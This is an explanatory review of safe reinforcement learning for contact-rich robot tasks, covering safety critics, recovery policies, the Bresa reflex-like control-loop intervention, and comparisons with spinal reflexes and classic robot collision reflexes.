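# Separating task learning from safety learning in robot reinforcement learning, and reflex-like safety interventions

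## How robots learn by trial and error, and what counts as unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Roboticists use it for jobs that are hard to program by hand, such as fitting parts together or feeding a cable through a wall. On a physical robot, some of the trials break things. One response is to split the learning in two. The *task policy* is a rule, learned from the score, that chooses actions to complete the task. Engineers separately train a second module to estimate danger and override the task policy when the danger is too great. In some designs this second module also runs faster than the task policy, and its designers compare it to a spinal reflex.

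### Learning from a score

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, built a task modelled on laying electric cable inside walls. A robot arm must push a peg 30 mm across through a channel 50 mm wide and about 70 cm long. The arm has no camera, so it finds the turns by bumping into the walls. Loose obstacles (heavy balls in simulation, piles of bolts on the real robot) partly block the way, and the arm must push them aside. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025), in *Bresa*, reused this maze with small changes.

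The *state* is the information the learner receives about its situation. In the *Bresa* version, it is twelve numbers: the position, velocity, force and torque at the arm's tip, each along three axes. An *action* is one choice the learner can make, here a shift of up to 3 cm along each of two directions, plus two stiffness settings. The *reward* is the score that follows each action. At every step, the maze task subtracts 100 times the distance to the exit in metres. It also subtracts 250 for a high-force collision and 500 for backing out through the entrance, and adds 1,000 for reaching the exit. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions. An *episode* is one attempt at the maze, which ends when the robot reaches the exit, has a high-force collision, backs out through the entrance or runs out of steps.

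Nobody shows the robot the right moves, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) highlights two difficulties that result. The robot must keep trying unfamiliar actions while also using what already works, and rewards often arrive long after the actions that produced them. In the maze, the bonus of 1,000 comes only after many moves, most of which looked unremarkable.

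A *value function* deals with the delay. It gives the total reward that a policy can expect from a state onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ is the reward for the action after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The 2024 maze experiment used γ = 0.9, so a bonus of 1,000 points is worth about 349 if it comes ten steps after the next action and about 122 if it comes twenty steps after.

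The robot cannot calculate V exactly without knowing the maze, so it learns an estimate. The *critic* holds this estimate, and the *actor* picks actions. As *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) explains, the critic supplies the actor with an error signal. The signal compares the old estimate with what happened next: r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the new state. Suppose the critic valued the peg's position at −150, the next move earned −20, and the critic values the new position at −100. With γ = 0.9, the error is −20 − 90 + 150 = +40. The move went better than expected, so training makes it more likely in future. A *safety critic* works similarly but estimates how likely an action in a given state is to lead to a violation, or how severe the violation would be.

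The maze figures show one weakness of relying only on a reward penalty to prevent hard collisions. A peg that stays stuck d metres from the exit loses 100d points per step, or about 1,000d in total after discounting. A peg that rams a wall loses 250 points plus that step's 100d, and then the episode ends. Beyond about 28 cm from the exit, ramming therefore loses fewer points than staying stuck. This comparison is crude, because a policy that has found the exit has better options than either. A larger penalty would remove the incentive to ram, but it would also make it more attractive to stay put and never push.

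### Two loops and a spring

A robot's task policy chooses each action, such as a 3 cm move, in a slow cycle called the *decision loop*. A low-level controller then carries out the action through motor commands in a faster cycle called the *control loop*. In *Bresa*, the controller draws a straight line to the target and moves along it in small steps, on an arm that runs at 1,000 cycles a second. The task policy normally chooses its next action when the peg is within 2 mm of the target or when time runs out. The time limit is needed because the target may lie behind a wall, where the peg can never reach it.

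Robots commonly run a fast control loop inside a slower decision loop. *Tune to Learn* (2026) describes a real robot arm whose learned policy makes 50 decisions a second while its controller runs 1,000 cycles a second, or 20 cycles per decision. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone whose planner updates about 10 times a second and whose flight controller updates about 200 times a second.

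Slowing a robot's decisions can reduce task success even when its execution rate stays the same. In *Wrench-ACT* (2026), an arm plugged in an industrial connector while the experimenters slowed only the policy, so the robot carried out the steps between decisions without new ones. Success fell from 80% at 50 decisions a second to 36% at 30 and 12% at one. The 80% figure is based on 50 attempts and the other two on 25 each. The experiment measured task success, so it doesn't show whether slower decisions also cause more violations.

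What the control loop does on contact depends on the controller. *Impedance control* makes the arm respond to contact like a spring and damper with adjustable stiffness. For a peg at rest the law is the one for a spring:

force = stiffness × position error

The position error is the distance between where the peg is and where the controller is trying to put it. While the peg moves, the controller also adds a damping term proportional to the velocity error. In the maze, the policy can set the stiffness anywhere from 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre. If the target lies 3 cm inside a wall, the peg presses on the wall with 9 newtons at the lowest stiffness and 30 at the highest, so the same intended movement can push gently or hard.

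In the simulated maze, Zhang and colleagues tested a soft arm, with its stiffness fixed at 300 newtons per metre. It committed the fewest violations of all the versions they compared, but it got stuck at the obstacles. A policy that could vary the stiffness learned to increase it at the obstacles and push through.

The spring law also explains accidents outside maze tasks. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) had a two-armed robot lift a 1 kg box by pressing its palms against the sides. They commanded each palm to a point inside the box, at depths from 7.5 to 17.5 cm. In simulation with a conventional position controller, deeper targets made the robot squeeze harder. On the real robot, the lift failed at 17.5 cm, when the controller became unstable and the arms shook violently.

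### Why contact makes safety hard

"Do not touch anything" is a workable safety rule for a delivery robot or a drone, but it is useless in the maze, where the robot can find its way only by touching the walls. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), uses the term *contact-rich* only for tasks that need sustained, changing contact, with motion and force tightly linked, such as inserting a peg, grinding a surface or massaging a person. Avoiding obstacles does not qualify, since a robot can do it without touching anything.

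The survey attributes much of the difficulty to abrupt change. A peg obeys different equations when it moves freely, strikes a wall, sticks against it or slides along it, and it can switch between these states almost instantly. A prediction that was accurate just before contact can be badly wrong just after. Position also becomes a less reliable measure of danger, because a tiny movement against a stiff surface produces a large force. In Nguyen and colleagues' peg-insertion test, the gap around the peg was 0.02 to 0.1 mm, far smaller than the error in the robot's estimate of the hole's position. Under stiff control, that error produces sideways force at the rim, and the peg can jam.

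A high force does not always mean that something is wrong. In *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks*, Parés-Morlans, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) recorded the force at a robot's wrist as it pushed a plug into a socket. The force was zero on the approach, rose as the robot searched for the opening with the plug, dropped almost to zero as the plug slid in, and rose sharply when it was fully seated. In a failed attempt the force also rose, because the plug was pressing on the rim. A rule that halts the robot at any sharp rise would therefore interrupt some successful insertions just as the plug was fully seated. A method for detecting danger in such tasks has to consider the circumstances of the force as well as its size.

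### Violations, and states that are already lost

A *violation* is an event the designer has declared unsafe, such as a collision, a dropped object or a contact force above a limit. Software commonly records a 1 for each step where a violation happens and a 0 otherwise. In the *Bresa* maze, the force limit is 30 newtons, about the weight of a 3 kg bag. Zhang and colleagues chose that figure as a compromise between safety and task success, not as a measured threshold for damage.

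The survey on contact-rich learning lists finer definitions of unsafe contact, including limits on how quickly a force rises and on its accumulated effect over time, as well as stricter limits for fragile surfaces. For robots that work beside people, the international standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 limit forces and speeds. The number of violations therefore depends on the limits the designer chose, and counts from experiments with different limits are not directly comparable.

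A robot can also be beyond rescue before any violation occurs. Picture a cart rolling towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate of at most a. Stopping takes a time of v/a, during which the average speed is v/2, so the cart needs a distance of

v²/(2a)

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) work through a version of this case in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, with a = 10 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the cart needs 5 m to stop. If only 4 m remain, it will hit the wall at roughly 4.5 metres per second even under full braking. A violation detector will still read 0 for about another half second, because the cart has not touched anything yet.

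The *feasible set* is the set of states from which the robot can still avoid every future violation. For the cart, it contains every combination of distance and speed where the distance is at least v²/(2a). *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) defines the states outside this set as those that are unsafe under every policy.

From any state in the feasible set, some sequence of actions will keep the robot safe, but a given policy may not choose it. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, some controllers that looked only a few steps ahead crashed the vehicle from starting points where prompt full braking would have saved it. The problem is worse for a policy in training, because the region it can handle safely typically starts small and grows as it learns.

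One line of algebra gives the boundary for the cart. The maze has no such simple formula, because its boundary depends on the peg's speed, the stiffness setting, and walls and bolts that the robot cannot see. A learned safety critic therefore has to estimate danger from examples, and its estimate has to rise early enough to prevent a violation. An alarm that goes off only when the force passes 30 newtons is too late, however often the robot checks the force.

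### Safety during training and safety afterwards

In the doctoral thesis *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence*, which includes the maze work, Zhang (2026) argues that a robot must be safe both while it learns and after it has learned. During training, the policy is poor and the robot tries unfamiliar actions in order to learn, so it may hit things too hard, jam, or damage a workpiece. After deployment, the policy is competent, but conditions may differ from those in training.

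Many researchers avoid the first problem by training in simulation, where collisions cause no damage. In the 2024 maze experiment, the simulated arm at first failed at the obstacles with too much force. After training, the policy completed all 100 simulated test runs without a violation. On the physical arm, it first succeeded in 4 of 5 trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. Zhang and colleagues attributed this failure to differences in physical dynamics and inaccurate force sensing in the simulator. After they retrained the policy with artificial noise in its observations, it succeeded in 6 of 6 trials.

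Those eleven trials are a small sample of how the arm behaves in deployment. The arm's violations during learning all happened in simulation. They indicate how unsafe training on real hardware might have been, provided the simulator gets contact forces roughly right, but simulators are least dependable when modeling contact.

Designers can build in safety in three main ways. They can add a separate safety module that estimates the risk of the task policy's actions and intervenes when the risk is too high, as *Bresa* does inside the control loop. They can use *constrained reinforcement learning*, which trains the task policy to maximise reward while keeping the expected safety cost under a limit. Or they can use a *shield*, computed from a model of the system, which corrects unsafe actions before the robot executes them and provably prevents violations as long as the model is accurate.

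## A task policy with a separate, faster safety critic

A robot that uses a single policy to complete a task and avoid danger must learn both at once. Researchers who separate the two argue that safety is easier to learn than the task, and that a robot can learn much of it before attempting the task. Alongside the task policy, they usually train a safety critic and a *recovery policy*, a learned rule that takes over from the task policy to move the robot out of danger. This design emerged in 2020, and in 2025 *Bresa* moved the critic's check from the decision loop into the faster control loop.

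### The case for separation

Danger usually develops over fewer steps than the task takes. A peg may need dozens of moves to get out of the maze, but whether it hits a wall too hard depends mostly on the next few. In the *Bresa* maze, Zhang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.90 for the reward and 0.675 for danger. As a rule of thumb, a discount factor γ puts most of the weight on the next 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about ten steps for the task and three for danger. In a simpler navigation task, a smaller discount factor for danger (0.75) than for the task (0.95) also worked better in their tests. A single score that mixed reward with penalties would have to use the same discount factor for both.

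A robot can also learn about danger without attempting the task. Before training the task policy in *SRL-VIC*, Zhang and colleagues ran a script that moved the simulated arm to one of six places in the maze and then pushed it in a random direction. The script gave no reward and recorded each move and whether it led to a violation. Of the 40,018 recorded moves, 185 involved a violation. A short script can make a robot bump into walls, but a person would struggle to demonstrate how to get through a maze by touch alone.

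*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest argument for separation. The paper points out that a robot has to explore to learn a task, but avoiding violations restricts exploration. A designer who combines the two goals in one objective must decide how heavily to penalize violations, which can be awkward, as the maze reward showed. With two policies, the task policy only has to pursue reward, and the recovery policy only has to reduce risk.

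The designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the recovery policy needs a threshold at which to take over. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, showed the effect of this threshold in a simulation where the direct route to a goal crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. The simulated robot took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 but crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. A designer may find it easier to choose a tolerable level of risk than a number of penalty points, but the choice still trades safety against speed.

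### What the critic learns

A safety critic assigns a number, Q, to each pair of state and action. A future with a violation k steps ahead has the value γᵏ, where k is 0 if the action itself causes the violation, 1 if the next action does, and so on. A future without violations has the value 0. Q is the average value of all the futures that might follow. If γ were 1, Q would be the probability that a violation ever happens. A smaller γ makes distant violations count for less.

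The critic learns Q one step at a time. Let c be 1 if the current step brings a violation and 0 if it does not. When c is 1, the episode ends and Q is 1. When c is 0, any violation is one step further away than it will be at the next step, so Q is γ times the next step's value, Q′. One formula covers both cases:

Q = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q′]

E[Q′] is the average of Q′ over everything that might happen next, including the next action. The factor (1 − c) removes the future term once a violation has ended the episode, which keeps Q between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between its current estimate and the right-hand side. Suppose a move causes no violation, γ is 0.65 and the critic's estimate for the next step is 0.5. The target for the move is then 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. If the move had caused a violation, the target would have been 1.

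The formula includes the robot's next action, so Q depends on the policy that chooses it. The same position can be dangerous under a reckless policy and harmless under a careful one. The feasible set, by contrast, depends only on what the robot could do.

A simple rule turns the critic's estimate into an intervention:

- If Q for the task policy's action is at or below the threshold, the robot executes that action.
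- If Q is above the threshold, the robot executes the recovery policy's action instead.

The recovery policy can learn directly from the critic, without a reward. Training adjusts it to choose actions with lower Q values.

### From rejecting actions to taking over

The earliest of these systems had a safety critic but no recovery policy. Srinivasan and colleagues trained a critic and a task policy on an easier task, in a setting where failures did little harm, and then moved both to a harder one. On the harder task, the robot sampled several actions, discarded those with an estimated risk above the threshold and chose among the rest. If none remained, it took the least risky action. A simulated four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it. A simulated hand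 dropped a cube less often with the critic, but learned to rotate the cube better without the critic.

Srinivasan and colleagues also proved a safety guarantee, but under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and every state without a violation must offer an action that leads to another such state. The cart from the previous section breaks the second assumption, because just before it hits the wall, even full braking can't prevent the collision.

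A critic that underestimates danger will let harmful actions through. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore biases its critic towards caution. An added training term raises Q, the critic's estimate of danger, for actions the current policy favours and lowers it for actions already in the recorded data, so untried actions tend to look more dangerous. If the critic rejects an action, the robot draws another, up to 100 times. Across five simulated tasks, the method reduced the rate of failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

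Both of these methods also used the critic to train the task policy, by penalising it for risky choices. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead trained the task policy only to maximise reward, and trained a recovery policy to take over from it. They compared this design with five methods that put safety into the task policy's objective or its reward. They gave the same pretrained critic to every competing method that used one, so most of the comparison tested how each method used the critic rather than how good the critic was.

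*Recovery RL* scored each method by its ratio of task successes to violations during training. In six simulated tasks, its method achieved 2 to 20 times the ratio of the next best method. On a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, the ratio was about three times as high. The robot experiment was small, with three training runs per method, but it is notable because the robot learned on real hardware.

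Further tests support the idea that a robot can learn about danger in advance. Performance fell sharply when Thananjeyan and colleagues skipped pretraining the critic and recovery policy, but much less when they pretrained both and stopped updating them during the task. In a task where a robot had to pull one block from a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded moves worked well instead of the usual 20,000.

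Escaping danger proved harder than detecting it. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the block tasks, a recovery policy trained directly against the critic did much worse than one that planned its escape with a learned model of the robot's motion. *SRL-VIC* and *Bresa* both train their recovery policies directly against the critic, even though their maze involves a lot of contact.

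### A recovery policy that keeps heading for the goal

He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, also paired a task policy with a separate safety critic, on a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 metres per second. They first trained the task policy in simulation to reach a goal quickly, with a penalty for collisions. They then ran the finished policy for 200,000 simulated episodes and used the results to train a network that predicts whether this policy will reach the goal without a collision. The network's inputs are the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the distances to obstacles in 11 directions. A negative output means the policy should succeed.

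He and colleagues trained the recovery policy separately, to follow velocity commands as quickly as possible. When the network's output reaches −0.05, the system searches for a velocity that is safe according to the network and brings the robot as close as possible to the goal, and the recovery policy follows it. The robot can therefore keep making progress while it avoids an obstacle, whereas the recovery policy in *Recovery RL* only reduces risk.

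In simulation, He and colleagues tested the task policy with and without this protection on crowded courses, and also tested a policy trained with constrained reinforcement learning:

| | Success | Collision | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Task policy with safety network and recovery policy | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
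| Constrained policy | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |

The protected robot collided about a quarter as often as the unprotected one and moved 13% slower. Its success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs saved from a collision ran out of time instead. He and colleagues also combined the two approaches by adding the safety network and recovery policy to the constrained policy. This reduced its collision rate from 9.1% to 2.8%, but also reduced its success rate from 77.4% to 70.5%.

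The physical robot succeeded in 9 or 10 of its 10 runs at each of three test sites. Its one collision in a dim corridor happened because the vision network failed to detect an object. The safety network was trained only on stationary obstacles, and He and colleagues warn that an object moving faster than the robot can move under its recovery policy may still hit it.

### *SRL-VIC*: adding stiffness to the choice of action

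*Recovery RL* treated contact with obstacles as something to avoid. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method in *SRL-VIC* for a maze in which the robot must touch the walls. The critic evaluates each move together with the stiffness the task policy chose for it, so a long push into a wall can be acceptable with a soft arm but too risky with a stiff one.

The critic and the recovery policy receive only six force and torque measurements from the arm's tip. The task policy also receives the tip's position, which it needs to find the exit. Zhang and colleagues withheld the position from the critic so that it could not memorise where the walls were and had to learn to recognise dangerous contact from forces and torques anywhere in the maze.

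They compared the full system with a version that had adjustable stiffness but no recovery mechanism, and with two versions that had the recovery mechanism but a fixed stiffness. The full system achieved the most successes, and only the permanently soft arm had fewer violations. The version without a recovery mechanism performed better overall than both fixed-stiffness versions, so adjustable stiffness accounts for much of the system's performance. Adding the recovery mechanism improved it further.

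Zhang and colleagues had the arm make 200 random moves to see what the critic had learned. Q was higher for longer and stiffer moves, and it spiked when the contact force did, although it did not simply follow the force. The critic was responding to sensible signals, but the test did not measure how often a high Q came before a real violation, or how far in advance.

The physical arm succeeded in 4 of 5 trials before it was retrained with noise and in 6 of 6 afterward. The noise drifted gradually instead of changing independently from one reading to the next. The real maze was about 14 cm longer than the simulated one. The arm also worked with most of the rearranged walls tested and with pegs from 1 to 4 cm across.

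In one maze with a new shape, the arm failed to find the exit but committed no violation. Separate learning would predict this result, because the task policy had learned a route through one maze, while the critic had learned about forces that occur in any maze. But this was only one maze, and the arm's compliance could also have kept the forces low.

### How *Bresa* interrupts an action

*SRL-VIC* checks each action once, before the arm starts to move. An action that looks safe then can become dangerous during the movement, for instance if the peg drifts off course or meets an obstacle. In his thesis, Zhang presents *Bresa* as a direct extension of *SRL-VIC* that addresses this problem by checking the action while the robot carries it out.

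Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as two nested loops:

1. The task policy chooses an action, such as a move of 3 cm at a certain stiffness.
2. The controller divides the path to the target into small moves. In the navigation task each one is 0.2 units long, so an action 3 units long becomes 15 small moves.
3. Before each small move, the critic calculates Q from the robot's current state and that move.
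4. If Q is at or below the threshold, the robot makes the move and measures its state again. The loop continues until the robot reaches the target, runs out of time, commits a violation or completes the task.
5. If Q is above the threshold, the control loop stops at once and the robot abandons the rest of the action. This interruption is the *reflex*.
6. The system stores what happened and updates its networks.
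7. After a reflex, the recovery policy chooses the next action.

The critic also checks the recovery policy's small moves, because they go through the same loop. The published procedure has no fallback if the critic rates those moves too dangerous as well. With the earlier safety critics by Srinivasan and Bharadhwaj, the robot took the least risky action available in that case.

When a reflex cuts an action short, the system stores the movement the robot made, not the one the task policy chose. Suppose the task policy chooses a move of 3 units to the right, and the reflex stops it after four small moves. Ignoring noise, the robot has travelled 0.8 units, so the system stores 0.8. If it stored 3, the networks would learn that a move of 3 units takes the robot only 0.8 units. Zhang and colleagues say that storing the executed action worked better in preliminary studies, but they give no figures.

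*Recovery RL* does the opposite for its task policy. When the recovery policy takes over, Thananjeyan and colleagues store the action the task policy proposed, together with the result of the recovery policy's action, so the task policy can learn that its proposal leads to a takeover. When they stored the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed its task, because the task policy could keep proposing the same dangerous action without learning its consequences.

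The two findings are compatible because *Recovery RL* replaces the whole action with an unrelated one, while *Bresa* first carries out part of the task policy's own action. But *Bresa* may still have the problem that Thananjeyan and colleagues found. After a reflex, the 3-unit move never enters the stored data, so the task policy gets no direct evidence that choosing it leads to an interruption.

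### What *Bresa* trains, and when

*Bresa* trains three networks. Zhang and colleagues train the task policy with soft actor-critic, which encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for varied choices as well as high scores. They train the other two with deep deterministic policy gradient, in which a critic learns to value actions and a policy learns to choose the actions the critic rates best, in this case those with the lowest risk.

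| Network | Aim of training | Method | Before the task begins | While the robot learns the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Maximise reward | Soft actor-critic | Untrained | Learns |
| Safety critic | Predict violations, with later ones counting for less | Deep deterministic policy gradient | Learns from scripted moves | Keeps learning |
| Recovery policy | Choose actions with low Q | Deep deterministic policy gradient | Learns from scripted moves | Keeps learning |

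The scripted moves include many short ones because the critic later has to evaluate short moves. Zhang and colleagues did all this training in simulation and did no further training on the physical arm. In both simulated tasks, *Bresa* had more successes and fewer violations than a baseline that checked each action only once.

### How early the alarm goes off

The discount factor and the threshold together determine how much warning the critic can give. In the navigation task, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.30 for both systems. They tuned the discount factors separately and arrived at 0.65 for *Bresa* and 0.80 for the baseline. If a violation is certain and the critic is exact, Q depends only on how many steps away the violation is:

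| Steps until the violation | Q with γ = 0.65 (*Bresa*) | Q with γ = 0.80 (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

In *Bresa*, the alarm goes off two steps before the violation, compared with five in the baseline. A plausible reason for the shorter warning is that the faster system checks again after the next small move, so it can wait longer before raising the alarm.

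A step here is one stored action, not one cycle of the control loop. In the navigation task, two uninterrupted actions of 3 units each contain 30 small moves. Stored actions vary in length, especially when reflexes cut them short, so the step counts in the table don't convert directly into distances or times.

In *Bresa*, the warning comes later when a violation is less certain. A 50% chance of a violation two steps ahead gives a Q of only 0.21, which is below the threshold. A distant danger and an unlikely one can also have the same Q. A value of 0.42 could mean a certain violation two steps ahead or a 42% chance of one on the current step.

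The same arithmetic applies to *SRL-VIC*, which used a discount factor of 0.65 and a threshold of 0.7. A violation that is certain to occur one step after an action has a value of only 0.65, below the threshold, so an exact critic would never reject an action that was itself sure to be harmless. If the actual critic rejected such an action, it overestimated the danger.

A short horizon suits a slow arm better than a fast vehicle. The cart from the previous section needs 5 m to stop from 10 m/s, a distance it covers in half a second at that speed. If its policy made 50 decisions a second, the critic would have to signal danger at least 25 steps before the collision. With a threshold of 0.30, that requires a discount factor of at least 0.953. He and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999999 for their running robot.

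The threshold can matter as much as the discount factor. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared learned critics on a simple system much like the cart, with a position, a speed and a controllable acceleration. A critic trained with Srinivasan and colleagues' method identified most of the safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. By contrast, when He and colleagues varied their threshold from −0.001 to −0.1, collisions stayed between 4.3% and 5.8%.

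The difference probably lies in what the networks predict. He and colleagues trained theirs so that the output changes sign at the boundary between success and failure, which makes zero a natural threshold. A discounted risk has no such natural threshold, and the same threshold gives a different amount of warning if a designer changes γ.

### How separate the two kinds of learning are

Zhang and colleagues describe *Bresa* as decoupling task learning from safety learning. This description is accurate for the networks and for most of their objectives. The task policy and the safety critic share no parameters, they use different discount factors, and the reward plays no part in the critic's training. The critic can also begin learning before the task policy exists.

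However, the task policy's reward sometimes includes a safety penalty. In the navigation task, the reward depends only on the distance to the goal, but in the maze it also includes the penalty for high-force collisions. The task policy in *Agile But Safe* has a collision penalty too. Of the systems with a recovery policy, *Recovery RL* comes closest to having a task policy that optimizes only for the task.

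The task policy and the safety critic also learn from shared experience. Once the robot starts on the task, *Bresa*'s critic learns from the states that the task policy leads the robot into. As the task policy improves, the robot reaches new parts of the maze, and the critic has to estimate danger there. The critic's formula also includes the robot's next action, so a change in the task policy can change the correct value of Q even in a familiar state. Every reflex, in turn, changes the experience the task policy learns from.

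In *Agile But Safe*, He and colleagues finish training the task policy before they train the safety network. The network learns to predict the failures of that particular policy, so its predictions might not hold if the policy were replaced.

A critic that stopped learning after pretraining would be closer to full independence. In *Recovery RL*, freezing both the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining reduced performance relatively little. Zhang and colleagues report no such test for *Bresa*, so it is unclear how much its critic relies on what it learns while the task policy is training.

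## What the comparison with animal reflexes explains

Zhang and colleagues present *Bresa* as an imitation of the vertebrate nervous system. In their diagram, the brain corresponds to the task policy, which makes slow, complex decisions. The spinal cord corresponds to the safety critic in the control loop, which responds faster and overrides those decisions. They add that evolution has equipped animals to cope with complex, dangerous surroundings. *REBot* (2025) draws the same comparison for a four-legged robot, which switches to a learned evasion policy when an obstacle approaches fast.

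The comparison is partly right. Some reflexes run through the spinal cord alone and are much faster than voluntary movement. But the brain shapes many fast responses in advance. Also, a withdrawal reflex responds to a stimulus, whereas *Bresa*'s critic predicts the outcome of a move.

### Two reflexes and their timing

A person who touches a hot stove pulls the hand away involuntarily. This *withdrawal reflex* starts in *nociceptors*, nerve endings that respond to heat or pressure strong enough to threaten tissue. Nerve fibres carry their signals to the spinal cord, where connecting cells pass them to the motor neurons that drive the muscles. *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* explains that the signals have to reach the motor neurons of several muscles because pulling back a whole limb involves several joints.

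The *stretch reflex* resists a sudden disturbance. When something knocks the arm and lengthens a muscle, the muscle contracts. Experimenters can time the response by jolting a volunteer's arm and recording the muscle's electrical activity. *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways* divides it into three parts:

| Response | Time after the jolt | Pathway |
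|---|---|---|
| Short-latency reflex | 20–45 ms | Spinal cord only |
| Long-latency reflex | 50–100 ms | Spinal cord and brain, including the motor cortex |
| Voluntary response | 100 ms at the earliest | More of the brain, with the faster circuits still active |

The short-latency reflex fits *Bresa*'s diagram well because it bypasses the brain and, according to *Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction*, resists voluntary control.

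The long-latency reflex fits the comparison badly because part of it depends on what the person is trying to do, even though it is faster than any voluntary response. *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex* cites experiments in which the reflex changed with the instructions people had received and with the location of their target. The brain can influence such an early response by preparing for it. *Preparation duration shapes the goal-directed tuning of stretch reflex responses* describes how the nervous system adjusts the arm's reaction to a disturbance while a person gets ready to move.

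A robot arm with adjustable stiffness works similarly. The task policy sets the stiffness in advance, and the arm then responds to contact without waiting for a new decision. The short-latency reflex also helps regulate the stiffness of muscles and joints, according to *Stabilizing stretch reflexes are modulated independently from the rapid release*. The nearest robotic counterpart of the stretch reflex is therefore impedance control. The maze arm already had this in *SRL-VIC*, and *Bresa* added something closer to a withdrawal reflex.

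### How the withdrawal reflex gets its aim

In an adult rat, each muscle has its own withdrawal circuit. *Spatial encoding in spinal sensorimotor circuits differs in different wild type mice* describes each circuit as most sensitive to the patch of skin that its muscle is best at pulling away.

Rats develop this precision after birth. *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity* notes that young pups are more likely to flick their tails towards a harmful stimulus than away from it. *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes* reports that harmless touch can also set off pups' withdrawal reflexes, and that the resulting movements are larger and longer than an adult's. Human infants show a similar refinement. In the recordings reported in *Changing Balance*, the withdrawal response became about 0.3 seconds shorter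 with each additional week of gestational age.

According to *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function*, genes lay down a crude map of the reflex's connections, and the rat's spontaneous movements refine it between about the 8th and 14th days after birth. When a muscle twitches, it deforms the skin, and the spinal cord strengthens the connections between that sensation and the movement. This refinement depends on accurate feedback. *Sensory feedback synchronizes motor and sensory neuronal networks* reports that the reflex made more errors when experimenters gave young rats false touch signals during their twitches.

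*Updating perspectives* adds that this tuning fails to develop if experimenters cut the spinal cord's connections with the brain, and disappears if they cut them later. Even the standard example of a spinal reflex therefore depends on the brain for its accuracy, although the brain takes no part in triggering it.

Once established, the reflex can be hard to change. In the human experiment mentioned earlier, it did not adapt when the joint position changed or after brief practice.

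### Reflexes that engineers wrote by hand

Robots had reflex-like control long before they had safety critics. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot whose control system was built in layers. The lowest layer moved the robot away from anything that approached and halted it when it was about to hit something. The second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Brooks debugged the lowest layer thoroughly and left it unchanged when he added the others. If a higher layer was too slow to produce a command, the lower layers still made the robot behave sensibly.

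Brooks called this a *subsumption architecture* because higher layers could take over the role of lower ones. When the robot had a direction to follow, the second layer suppressed the command to run away and replaced it with a heading that steered around the obstacles. In *Bresa*, the priority is reversed, and the fast layer interrupts the slow one. Brooks's robot spent several hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room without a collision, although he notes that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

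An arm that works beside people also has to detect collisions it failed to avoid. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, survey methods that use only the arm's internal measurements, without touch sensors. One of them monitors momentum. In simplified form:

external force = rate of change of momentum − motor force after friction

Suppose the motors push a sliding part with a force of 10 newtons, after subtracting friction, for 10 milliseconds. Its momentum should rise by 0.1 newton-seconds. If it rises by only 0.06, something has pushed back with an average force of 4 newtons. For a whole arm, the calculation must also include gravity and the effect of each joint's motion on the others.

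The designer must decide how large a discrepancy counts as a collision. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one misses light contacts. Because collisions develop quickly, Haddadin and colleagues recommend building the reaction into the lowest level of control. Deciding what to do afterwards requires information about the wider surroundings, so they argue that the control level cannot do it alone.

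Stopping is the simplest reaction, but it can cause harm. If an arm has pinned someone's hand to a table, stopping keeps the hand trapped. Pulling back may cause a second collision. Going limp, with the motors supporting only the arm's own weight, lets the person push it away but may spill whatever the arm is holding. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, therefore classify reflexes by what they do to the task:

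- A *task-preserving* reflex keeps to the planned path but changes the timing.
- A *task-relaxing* reflex gives way in some directions and follows the plan in the others.
- A *task-abandoning* reflex drops the plan, for example by braking, retracting or going limp.

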